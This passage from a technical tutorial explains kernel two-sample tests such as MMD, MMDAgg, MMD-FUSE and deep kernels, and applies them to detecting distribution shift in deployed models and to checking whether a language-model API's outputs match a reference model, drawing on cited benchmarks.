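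Maximising J can mislead when samples are small, because it ignores the second term. At η = 0.1, J is 0.144, only 12% lower than at η = 1, but the noise that the threshold must allow for is much larger relative to σ. With 80 points per sample, the power is roughly 30%.

The larger drawback is that data used for training can't be used for the test. A small training set gives a poor estimate of J, but enlarging it leaves fewer points for the test. If there are many candidate kernels, the one with the highest estimated J may simply fit noise in the training set, which reduces the test's power but doesn't affect its false alarm rate.

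### Why the kernel must not be tuned on the tested data

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) includes a "naive" baseline that skips the split and uses all the data both to choose the kernel and to run the test. The paper points out that this baseline uses the wrong null distribution, one that is valid only after a split.

In an extreme case, the two samples have 100 points each, all distinct, and a very flexible model learns a function g that equals 1 on every point of X and −1 on every point of Y. The kernel k(x, y) = g(x)g(y) is positive definite, and its biased estimate of squared MMD is (1 − (−1))² = 4, the maximum. After a random reshuffle, each group contains both values, and the estimate averages about 0.02. The permutation test therefore raises an alarm practically every time, even if P equals Q.

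The test fitted the kernel to the original split and then reused it on the reshuffled splits, which breaks the exchangeability that the permutation guarantee needs. Refitting the kernel for every reshuffle would avoid this, but with a neural network it would mean training a thousand models to get one p-value. Picking the best of a dozen bandwidths on the original split causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

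### Deep kernels

For images or text, no bandwidth on the raw data may be adequate, because the distance between two images in pixels says little about what they depict. A deep kernel first passes the data through a neural network φ. Liu and co-workers' design from 2020 is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y)

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels, one on the network's features and the other on the raw data. The network's weights, the two bandwidths and ε are all trained to maximise J on the training part. The term ε · q keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network maps different inputs to the same features.

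A related method trains a classifier to tell the samples apart and tests whether its accuracy on held-out data beats chance. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* describes such classifier tests as essentially a special case of learned kernels, and reports that the more general deep kernels tend to work better. Both need enough training data, because with only a few hundred points a network can separate the training samples by memorising them, and the resulting kernel may be worthless on the held-out data. The paper's remedy is to learn from related testing problems first.

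### Combining many bandwidths without a split

The alternative is to use every candidate kernel on all the data and correct for having tried several. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) traces this approach through work by Fromont and co-workers to MMDAgg, which *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduced. With r bandwidths and equal weights, MMDAgg works as follows:

1. Compute the estimate for each bandwidth, on the original split and on a set of reshuffles.
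2. Run each bandwidth's test at level u/r, and raise an alarm if any of them rejects.
3. Find the largest u for which no more than a share α of a second set of reshuffles would raise an alarm.

Setting u = α would be the Bonferroni correction, but u can be larger because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results. With ten bandwidths, each test could run at the full 5% if the tests were identical, but only at about 0.5% if they were independent. The second set of reshuffles determines the right level between these limits.

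MMD-FUSE, by Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), merges the estimates into one number before testing. In its basic form, which *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) writes out, the statistic is

(1/b) · log(average over kernels of exp(b · MMD²))

A large b brings the merged statistic close to the maximum over kernels, and a small b brings it close to the average. A single permutation test on this statistic gives the threshold. The data don't need to be split, because every reshuffle goes through the same merging step. The kernels may even depend on the data, including through a trained network, as long as the training doesn't use information about which sample each point came from.

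Taking a plain maximum works badly because estimates from different kernels have different scales. For two samples of 1,000 from N(0, 1), the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.00077 with η = 1 and 0.00003 with η = 10, so noise in the first would hide a clear signal in the second. Biggs and colleagues therefore normalise the values first. The variant in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) divides by the square root of the average squared kernel value. This helps with narrow kernels, but the divisor is close to 1 for wide kernels, so the difference in scale between η = 1 and η = 10 remains. MMDAgg avoids the problem by giving each bandwidth its own threshold.

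The drawback of both methods is the computation they require, which grows with the number of kernels times the number of reshuffles. English and colleagues used two sets of 1,999 resamples for MMDAgg in their experiments.

### Power on two benchmarks

English and colleagues ran these methods on the same data, with 1,000 repetitions and a 5% false alarm rate. For the digits column, they compared handwritten digits of all ten kinds with a set lacking 4, 6 and 8, using 200 images per sample, each shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The MMD rows with a single bandwidth use a Gaussian kernel.

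| Method | Blobs, n = 90 | Blobs, n = 180 | Blobs, n = 360 | Digits, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, median bandwidth | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on half the data | 0.097 | 0.195 | 0.557 | 0.091 |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on n extra points per sample | 0.203 | 0.514 | 0.962 | 0.158 |
| MMDAgg | 0.123 | 0.405 | 0.935 | 0.585 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.931 | 0.622 |
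| Random-forest classifier | 0.058 | 0.181 | 0.559 | 0.433 |
| English and colleagues' test | 0.141 | 0.526 | 0.999 | 0.769 |

When P equalled Q, all the methods raised alarms in 3.4% to 6.1% of trials, so the differences in power are real.

On Blobs, splitting reduces power mostly because it leaves fewer points for the test. With 360 points per sample, a split test uses 180 to choose the bandwidth and 180 to test. Its power is 0.557, close to the 0.514 achieved with 180 test points and 180 extra ones. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE reach 0.93 with the same 360 points because they don't set any aside for selection.

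The digit results are weaker evidence against a single bandwidth. The single-kernel tests divide each coordinate by the median difference between images in that coordinate, with a floor of 0.0001. A block of pixels that is blank in three quarters of the images has a median difference of zero, so its value is divided by 0.0001, and a trace of ink there can reduce the similarity between two images to almost zero. This may be why even a bandwidth chosen on extra data did so poorly. The same rule would be risky for any data with many sparse features.

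The test in the last row isn't based on MMD. It pairs every point of X with every point of Y, moves a fraction t of the way from one to the other, and adds noise. If P equals Q, the resulting distributions at t and 1 − t are the same, so the test measures the divergence between them. It also combines several noise levels, but it first converts each statistic to its rank among the reshuffles, which removes all differences of scale. The paper's only benchmarks are blobs and digits, and the test has yet to be tried on higher-dimensional data.

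### How small a difference a test can detect

Benchmarks cover only a few pairs of distributions. Theorists study the separation boundary, the smallest difference that a test detects with high probability for every pair in some class. The class has to limit how rough the difference can be, because no test has power against arbitrarily fine detail.

Suppose P and Q have densities p and q on Rᵈ whose difference has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives with finite squared size. Measure the difference by ‖p − q‖, the root of the integral of (p − q)². The best bandwidth follows from a short calculation. A kernel of bandwidth η, scaled to have total weight 1, blurs away frequencies above about 1/η, and for smoothness s these account for at most a multiple of η^(2s) in ‖p − q‖². The noise in the squared estimate is of order 1/(n · η^(d/2)). The two are equal when η is of order n^(−2/(4s+d)),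 and the smallest detectable ‖p − q‖ is then of order

n^(−2s/(4s+d))

No test can improve on this rate. A fixed bandwidth does not achieve it, because the bandwidth has to shrink as the sample grows. MMDAgg achieves it without knowing s, up to a factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size.

The error bound for MMD itself does not depend on the dimension d, but the amount of data needed to detect smaller differences depends on it strongly. For s = 2, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 4.8 times as much data when d = 1, 23 times when d = 10, and 134 million times when d = 100.

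### Why the plain MMD test is not optimal

In *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022) extend the question to general spaces, where densities on Rᵈ may not exist. They compare both distributions with their average, R = (P + Q)/2. The function u is the relative excess of P over R at each point, so it is 1 where only P has probability, −1 where only Q does, and 0 where they agree. The average of u² under R, written ρ², measures the total difference between P and Q on a scale from 0 to 1.

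The kernel has principal directions under R with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which shrink toward zero. If uᵢ is the component of u in direction i, then

MMD² = 4 Σ λᵢuᵢ², whereas ρ² = Σ uᵢ²

when u lies entirely in those directions. MMD multiplies each part of the difference by an eigenvalue, so a difference in the later directions almost disappears.

How much this costs depends on a smoothness index θ, which requires the sum of uᵢ²/λᵢ^(2θ) to stay bounded. A larger θ confines the difference more tightly to the leading directions. Put the whole difference into one direction i. The smoothness condition then keeps λᵢ above a multiple of ρ^(1/θ), so in the worst case MMD² is of order (ρ²)^(1 + 1/(2θ)). The test needs MMD² to be at least of order 1/n. The smallest detectable ρ² is therefore of order

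n^(−2θ/(2θ+1))

Hagrass and colleagues prove that the plain test does no better, whether its threshold comes from a bound or from permutations. If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−β) and θ is at least 1/2, the best possible boundary is n^(−4θβ/(4θβ+1)), which is always smaller than the plain test's. With θ = 1/2 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/2 for the plain test and −4/5 for an optimal one. Halving the smallest detectable ρ² then takes four times as much data with the plain MMD test and about 2.4 times as much with an optimal test.

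The usual estimators are still optimal for estimating MMD, but MMD itself is not the best quantity for deciding whether P equals Q.

### Spectral regularisation

The regularised test undoes most of this weighting by replacing each eigenvalue λᵢ with a weight such as λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is a small positive number. Directions with eigenvalues well above τ then count almost equally, while those with eigenvalues far below τ still count for little because they cannot be estimated reliably from the data. For N(0, 1) and η = 1, the four largest eigenvalues fall from 0.236 to 0.016. With τ = 0.01, their weights become 0.96, 0.93, 0.77 and 0.62, so the first direction counts 1.6 times as much as the fourth instead of fifteen times as much.

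The method sets aside s points from each sample to estimate the directions and eigenvalues, uses the rest to estimate the mean embeddings, and sets its threshold by permutation. With a suitable τ, it reaches the best possible boundary in the case above. The right τ depends on θ and β, which are unknown, so the practical version runs the test over a grid of values for τ and the bandwidth, with a Bonferroni correction. This raises the boundary by only a slowly growing factor.

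In simulations with 500 repetitions, the regularised test outperformed MMDAgg on the harder digit comparisons, with 500 images per sample, and on uniform densities with many small bumps. For a Gaussian mean shift with 200 points per sample, a test based on energy distance performed slightly better than the regularised test, and MMDAgg performed poorly in high dimensions.

The false alarm control in these experiments is weaker than the theorems imply. The grid has more than 300 combinations of τ and bandwidth, but the experiments used only 250 permutations, far too few to estimate a threshold at level 0.05/300. Observed false alarm rates were between 0.8% and 3.8%, but they reached 9.4% with 100 permutations. Hagrass and colleagues acknowledge that the number of permutations is critical. Anyone using the method should check the false alarm rate on data known to contain no shift.

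### Truncation and other divergences in work from 2026

The truncated test of Lacroix and colleagues regularises by weighting the first T directions equally and discarding the rest instead of damping them. It cannot detect a difference confined to the discarded directions, and the optimality theorems of Hagrass and colleagues do not cover this kind of cutoff.

The method is attractive because its threshold needs neither permutations nor a data split. However, its finite-sample guarantee applies only when the gaps between eigenvalues are large compared with 1/√n. For N(0, 1) with η = 1, T = 2 and a 5% false alarm rate, the theorem's first condition alone requires about 350,000 points per sample. At ordinary sample sizes, the evidence for the method therefore comes from simulations.

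*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) replaces the MMD with an f-divergence, which averages a convex function f of the density ratio dP/dQ under Q. The test estimates the ratio with a kernel method on one part of the data, evaluates the divergence on the other part, and calibrates it with permutations. The hockey-stick divergence, for example, uses f(t) = max(t − γ, 0), so it counts only regions where P's density is more than γ times Q's. It can detect a sharp local excess that a smooth witness function averages away.

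In experiments, no single divergence consistently performed best, though in most settings at least one did well. The f-Agg test therefore combines the divergences, using the same aggregation idea as MMDAgg. The smallest divergence it is guaranteed to detect shrinks slowly with sample size. Even under the most favourable smoothness condition analysed, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving that divergence takes 64 times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit and, for most of the divergences, stays away from zero.

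### A decision table

The sample sizes below are rules of thumb drawn from these results, not limits that anyone has proved. Every row assumes a permutation threshold.

| Points per sample | Dimension | Expected shift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Mainly in the means | One Gaussian kernel, at the median distance or wider |
| Any | Low | At a known scale, for example from past incidents | One bandwidth at that scale, fixed before the data arrive |
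| Up to a few thousand | Low or moderate | Unknown | MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE on all the data |
| Up to about 1,000 | High, such as images or text | Unknown | MMDAgg or MMD-FUSE on features from a network trained on other data |
| Several thousand or more | High | Unknown, but likely to follow a learnable pattern | A deep kernel, trained on one part and tested on the other |
| Several hundred to a few thousand | Any | Fine detail spread over the data | Spectral regularisation, with a short grid and many permutations |
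| Several hundred to a few thousand | Any | Confined to a small region | f-Agg, or MMDAgg with narrow bandwidths included |
| 100,000 or more | Any | Unknown | A bandwidth chosen on a separate part, then a fast approximation of MMD on the rest |

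## Comparing training data with deployment data

To check whether a model still receives the kind of data it was validated on, someone has to decide which data to compare and in what form, as well as choosing a kernel and a threshold. A reasonable default procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside a few thousand data points from the population on which the team validated the model, leaving out anything the model trained on. This is the reference sample.
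2. Run these points through a fixed network and store its features, along with the model's own outputs.
3. Collect deployment data over a window of time and compute the same features and outputs.
4. Choose a kernel. A Gaussian kernel with the median distance between reference points as its bandwidth is a simple start. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE cover several bandwidths at once.
5. Run a permutation test at a level that allows for repeated testing.
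6. After an alarm, use the witness function to find the inputs responsible.

### Why held-out data make a safer reference

The training set can be a poor reference because a network often responds differently to the points it learned from than to new points, even if both come from the same source. For example, a classifier that has memorised its training images makes near-certain predictions for all of them. Suppose its predictions are uncertain for a tenth of new images. The MMD between its outputs on training and new images can then be as large as 0.1 · √2, or about 0.14, although the distribution of images has not changed. With 1,000 points per sample, a test would probably raise an alarm every week.

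The permutation test fails here because the network was trained on one sample and not the other, so the two sets of features are not exchangeable. Held-out data and deployment data are both new to the network, so their features are exchangeable if nothing has shifted. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) used held-out data in *Failing Loudly*, fitting their features on training data and then comparing validation data with test data.

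Comparing each week's data with the previous week's can miss slow changes. In the running example, if the mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations a week, the MMD between consecutive weeks is only about 0.022, but after ten weeks the MMD from the starting point is 0.217. The reference should therefore stay fixed until the model changes. An industrial monitor in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) replaces its reference window only after an alarm has led to retraining.

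### The representation limits what the test can find

Computing MMD on features φ(x) is equivalent to computing it on the raw data with the kernel k(φ(x), φ(y)). It compares the distribution of φ(x) under P with its distribution under Q. If these distributions match, the MMD is zero however much the raw data differ, and a larger sample would not help detect the difference. Rabanser and colleagues note that such cases are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very rare when nobody is trying to defeat the monitor.

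*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared MMD on network features with Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests on the diagnostic model's outputs. A KS test compares one variable at a time, using the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The study simulated shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, and drew 200 pairs of samples for each setting.

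When the proportion of women among the X-ray patients changed, the tests on model outputs raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, no more often than by chance. MMD on features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected 85% of these shifts on average with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. Features from the diagnostic model itself did worse because its training had favoured information about pneumonia, which is only weakly related to a patient's sex.

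A self-supervised network trained on everyday photographs did as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a team may not need to train its own.

Tests on model outputs, however, were much better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. MMD on features detected fewer than half of them on average, even with 1,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 test images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift they tried more than 80% of the time.

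### Choosing the window and the bandwidth

A longer window gives the test more data but delays the alarm. It can also dilute a recent change. If a share ε of the deployment data comes from a new distribution R and the rest still follows P, the mean embedding of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R, so

MMD(P, Q) = ε · MMD(P, R)

When only a tenth of the data has changed, the distance is a tenth as large as if all of it had, and detecting the change as clearly takes about a hundred times as many points. A team can use a short window to detect large, sudden changes and a long one to detect small, lasting changes, and correct for running both tests. For images, a team could start with 500 test images and at most 2,000 reference images, which Roschewitz and colleagues found were enough to detect and classify most of their simulated shifts.

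Setting the bandwidth once, from the reference sample, keeps MMD values from different weeks on the same scale, so a team can plot them over time. The monitor in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead recalculates the bandwidth from a pooled sample of reference and recent features.

### Finding the inputs behind an alarm

Write w(t) for the average similarity of t to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the deployment sample. This is the estimated witness function before scaling. Averaging w over each sample gives

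MMD_b² = (average of w over the reference sample) − (average of w over the deployment sample)

Each data point therefore contributes a definite amount to the squared distance, so an analyst can add up the contributions by hospital, customer or language. For the samples {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, w is 0.330 at 0, 0.157 at 1, −0.157 at 2 and −0.330 at 3. The contributions of 1 and 2 cancel, and the points 0 and 3 contribute 0.110 each, for a total of 0.220.

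Analysts can sort the deployment points by w and look at the most negative ones, which belong to groups that have become more common. The reference points with the highest w show what has become rare. The calculation of w at a deployment point should leave out that point's similarity to itself, which would make every deployment point look slightly over-represented.

Suppose the reference data fall evenly into ten dissimilar groups, and an eleventh group now makes up 5% of deployment data. If two members of the same group have an average similarity of 0.6, then w is about −0.03 in the new group and 0.003 in each of the old ones. With 1,000 points per sample, chance variation in the size of an old group moves w by about 0.008, so the new group stands out. A single strange input does not stand out, because neither sample contains anything similar and w is close to zero, so finding isolated anomalies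 requires an outlier detector.

To find what had shifted, Rabanser and colleagues trained a domain classifier to tell reference data from deployment data, then looked at the images it most confidently assigned to one side. Their tests detected a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, even though the two sets are supposed to come from the same distribution. Many of the most anomalous images were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

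### Shifts in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

A model predicts a label y from an input x. Three kinds of distribution shift differ in which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Can MMD on unlabelled inputs detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The chance of each label, given the input | Yes, if the representation keeps the difference |
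| Label shift | How common each label is | The inputs that go with each label | Yes, but the signal is often weak |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label, given the input | How common each input is | No |

A new X-ray scanner can cause covariate shift, and an outbreak of pneumonia can cause label shift. A recession can cause concept shift by making the same loan applications more likely to end in default. Real changes often combine several of these shifts.

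Under label shift, the MMD between training and deployment inputs follows from the mixture formula. Let μ₁ be the mean embedding of inputs with the disease and μ₀ that of inputs without it. If the share of disease cases rises from π to π′, the mean embedding of all inputs moves by (π′ − π)(μ₁ − μ₀). The MMD is therefore the change in share multiplied by the MMD between inputs with and without the disease.

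Suppose the share of sick patients doubles from 10% to 20%. If the features of sick and healthy patients differ by half a standard deviation, as in the running example, the MMD is only 0.022. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution typically give 0.029, so the change would be easy to miss. The outputs of an accurate classifier separate the two groups much more, and the MMD computed on those outputs could reach 0.14. This probably explains why Roschewitz and colleagues found outputs much better than general features for detecting changes in disease rates.

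They also used the distinction between label shift and covariate shift to classify alarms. Their method estimates the new label proportions from the model's outputs, resamples the reference data to match, and repeats the test on features. If the test no longer finds a difference, the method attributes the alarm to label shift. Otherwise, it attributes the remaining difference to covariate shift, and a further test on the outputs checks whether the label proportions also changed. With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure label shifts and 85% of mixed ones. It cannot identify concept shift, because it uses no deployment labels.

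In a pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution before and after, so their MMD is exactly zero. Adding the model's predictions does not help, because if the model is a fixed function of x, the joint distribution of inputs and predictions is also unchanged. Detecting concept shift requires true labels, or at least some measurement of the outcome. With labels, MMD can compare the pairs (x, y) directly.

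### Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark

In *Failing Loudly*, which set the pattern for later studies, Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They added noise, rotated and repositioned images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected. They repeated each experiment on five random splits and tested for shift at a 5% significance level. The table gives the share of shifts detected for different numbers of test images. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it takes a lot of computation.

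| Method | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on a classifier's output probabilities | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| MMD on output probabilities | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| Domain classifier | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

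An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input. Here, even one with random weights produced a better representation for MMD than the raw pixels. The domain classifier did poorly with few images because half of them had to be used for training, leaving only the other half for the test.

One-variable tests on output probabilities did best overall, although they need a strict correction for testing each class separately. One likely reason is that a KS test depends only on the order of the values. If a classifier's typical confidence falls from 0.9999 in training to 0.99 in deployment, most deployment values rank below most training values, so the KS statistic is large. Under a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth near 1, those two confidence values are almost identical. Applying MMD to the logits, the scores from which the classifier calculates its probabilities, would spread such values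 out.

The kernel may also have weakened MMD on the other representations. The printed formula divides the squared distance between two points by the median distance instead of its square. For standard Gaussian features in 32 dimensions, the median distance is about 8, so a typical pair would have a similarity of e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.61 under the usual median heuristic. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the kernel was probably too narrow for many representations.

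Shifts that affected only some of the images were hard for every method to detect. With 1,000 test images, MMD on autoencoder features detected 78% of shifts that affected every image but only 44% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images.

### Retinal images and the case for classifiers

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) uses 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients to study subgroup shifts, in which deployment data come from only one part of the original population. Each image still looks ordinary on its own, so an outlier detector cannot detect the shift.

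They compared a deep-kernel MMD test with a domain classifier. For each shift, they trained both on one part of the data and tested them on another. The MMD test used 96 × 96 pixel images to save memory, so they also ran the classifier at that size. The table gives detection rates with 1,000 training images and 500 test images.

| Shift in the deployment data | Deep-kernel MMD, 96 × 96 | Classifier, 96 × 96 | Classifier, 512 × 512 |
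|---|---|---|---|
| Only images of the lowest accepted quality | 0.42 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Only patients with other conditions as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only one ethnic group | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Only women | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The classifier was far better than MMD at detecting the quality shift. It also needed fewer test images to detect the shift to patients with other conditions. With 100 images at the lower resolution, it detected 94% of those shifts, while MMD detected 40%. But MMD did better on the ethnicity shift with 500 images. Only the classifier became useful for detecting the shift to women only, and this took 30,000 training images, at which point it detected 79% of cases.

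Koch and colleagues suspect that the classifier did better because researchers have much more experience training classifiers than kernels. The details of the two tests support this, since a classifier test is a special case of a test with a learned kernel, and the comparison was therefore largely between two ways of training a kernel. Koch and colleagues trained the deep kernel to maximise the estimated MMD rather than its ratio to the noise, because using the ratio had brought no benefit in their earlier work.

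Replacing the classifier's 50-layer network with a shallow one lowered its detection rate for the quality shift from 1.00 to 0.18.

### Online shopping data

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) began *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* by repeating part of Rabanser and colleagues' 2019 benchmark. Their detection rate for MMD with 1,000 images was within 0.007 of the original, and the average error for each of the three methods was between 0.03 and 0.053, so the 2019 results do not depend on one team's code.

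They then tested both methods on artificial data streams in which the inputs kept the same distribution and only the rule for assigning labels changed. MMD on inputs and labels together detected the change in all five families of streams, while KS tests on each column detected no change in two of them. If a rule first assigns label 1 to positive inputs and later to negative ones, the distribution of inputs and the proportion of labels can both stay the same, in which case testing each column separately cannot detect the change.

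In the largest experiment, Pullu and colleagues used a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They attached an artificial label to each row and changed the labelling rule partway through. They then divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks and compared each with a fixed reference on eleven columns, including the label. When the new rule changed between 5% and 10% of the labels overall, MMD with random Fourier features flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. The sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional distances over random directions, flagged 82.7% and about 10%, respectively. When the rule changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, MMD detected nothing.

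KS tests on each column flagged every block, whether or not it had changed, because two columns held identification numbers that differed between the reference and every block. The gap between the cumulative distributions was about 0.20 in those columns and only 0.06 in the label column. But the 5% threshold for a single KS test at these sample sizes is about 0.017, so a test on the label column alone would have detected the change.

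The exact MMD test, which used 3,000 rows per sample, also flagged 98.4% of unaffected blocks. Pullu and colleagues suggest that small differences in bandwidth between blocks were responsible. A simpler explanation is that the blocks did differ from the reference, in their identification numbers and ordinary traffic, and a permutation test flags any such difference as a shift. The version with random features avoided these alarms because its threshold came from blocks before the change and so allowed for ordinary variation. The sliced Wasserstein distance had no such calibration, which explains at least part of its higher false alarm rate.

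### Satellite images and malware

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial and satellite scenes and applied them to two others. On one of the new collections, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then tested the networks' features for shift in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

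Larger windows generally improved detection. In the comparison described most fully, the Cramér–von Mises test was reliable with 16 images, while the other methods, including MMD, needed more. This test compares one variable at a time by adding up squared gaps between cumulative distributions. The paper does not explain the result, but images from a different collection may differ in many individual features, which would suit one-variable tests. The detection rates cover only shifted windows, so they do not measure how often each test would raise false alarms. MMD was among the quickest tests to compute because its software ran on a graphics processor.

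In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used drift alarms to decide when to retrain a malware classifier. They sorted 23,190 samples of Android malware by date and divided them into batches of 50. They compared MMD with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around one batch and raises an alarm when the proportion of points outside it changes.

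| Retraining rule | Average accuracy (neural network) | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.825 | all |
| Retrain after an MMD alarm | 0.938 | about 69% |
| Retrain after a one-class alarm | 0.949 | about 65% |
| Retrain at every batch | 0.967 | none |

Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD responds to any statistical change, while the one-class method picks out the changes that matter to a classifier. The difference in results could also come from the experiment's design. MMD compared each batch with the one just before it, so it could miss slow changes, whereas the one-class method kept its old boundary until an alarm. They also tried 540 settings for the one-class method and only 100 for MMD, and chose among them using the same accuracy figures they reported. Under these conditions, a difference of 0.011 is too small to settle which method is better.

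Across these studies, no method is best in every case. One-variable tests need little compute and work well when the shift is visible in single features or model outputs. MMD is the better choice when the relationships between features change, or when there is too little deployment data to train a classifier. When there are thousands of examples and the visual difference is subtle, other methods rarely outperform a well-trained domain classifier.

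### Typical errors

Teams can easily mistake a regular cycle for a shift. Suppose weekend and weekday traffic differ by an MMD of 0.217, and the reference covers a full week with equal traffic every day. Every window containing only weekend data is then 5/7 · 0.217, or 0.155, from the reference. With 1,000 points per sample, that is about three times the exact threshold in the running example. In the Trendyol data, one block before the change gave an MMD statistic about twenty times the average for its neighbours, which Pullu and colleagues traced to daytime traffic patterns. Teams can avoid this mistake by comparing matching periods, such as Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, or by setting the threshold from past periods with the same cycles. They cannot tell whether a difference in December is normal if they collected the reference only in summer.

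With small windows, the test often misses real shifts. With 16 points in each sample, an MMD test detects a shift of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. Before relying on a monitor, a team can add known shifts to old data and measure how often the test detects them at the chosen window size.

Correlated data make a sample look larger than it is. A mammography exam usually produces four images of the same patient. If the correlation ρ between those images is 0.5, then 1,000 images carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore sampled and reshuffled whole exams. Successive frames of a video also need to be kept together.

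Very large windows make the test sensitive to differences that don't matter in practice. In the running example, with a million points per sample, a shift in the mean of 0.005 standard deviations would usually raise an alarm. The leaning sixes in MNIST are a real example of a clear statistical difference with no visible effect on the classifier. A team with this much data can raise an alarm only when the estimated MMD exceeds both the test threshold and a minimum size. One way to choose the minimum is to calculate the MMD between past periods in which the model performed equally well on labelled data.

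## Comparing the outputs of language models

Many people use language models through a commercial service that returns only text. The company running the service may have changed the model, for example by quantising it (storing its weights with fewer bits) to reduce costs. A customer can check by collecting texts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether both samples come from the same distribution. This is a two-sample problem, where P is the distribution of texts from the trusted copy and Q is the distribution of texts from the service. The trusted copy can be the published weights of an open model, or the same service at an earlier date.

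Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built such a test on MMD in *Model Equality Testing*. Each data point is a prompt x paired with a completion y, the text the model writes in reply. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. Choose m prompts. The main experiments used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Draw prompts at random and collect N completions from each source with the same settings. The usual sample was 250 completions of up to 50 tokens, or about 10 per prompt.
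3. Compute the unbiased estimate of squared MMD with a kernel that is zero for different prompts and otherwise compares the two completions.
4. Draw both samples from the reference model 1,000 times to learn how large the estimate gets by chance, and raise an alarm if the real estimate is in the top 5%.

A permutation test can replace step 4. It needs no extra reference texts, and it gave similar power.

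With m equally likely prompts, the squared MMD is the average of the squared MMDs for the separate prompts, divided by m. (The paper's formula omits the division, which doesn't affect the test.)

### The Hamming kernel and what it misses

With 25 prompts and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible pairs of prompt and completion, so the choice of kernel matters a great deal. Gao and colleagues compared three kernels. The exact-match kernel is 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. The all-substrings kernel counts every sequence of tokens that the completions share. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where they have the same token.

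The first two are characteristic, but the Hamming kernel is not. Its feature map has one entry for each combination of position and token, so the mean embedding is a list of how often each token appears at each position. For one prompt,

MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (P(yᵢ = v) − Q(yᵢ = v))²

where i runs over positions and v over tokens. Two models with the same token frequencies at every position have an MMD of zero, however differently they combine the tokens.

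Suppose a prompt asks for an American city, and every answer has two tokens.

| Answer | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 1/4 |
| Los York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of Q's answers are nonsense, but under both models the first token is "New" or "Los" with equal probability, and the second is "York" or "Angeles" with equal probability. Two answers therefore match at one position on average, whether both come from P, both from Q, or one from each. The squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so no amount of data would reveal the difference between the models with this kernel. With the exact-match kernel, the average similarities are 1/2 within P, 1/4 within Q and 1/4 between them, so the squared MMD is 1/4.

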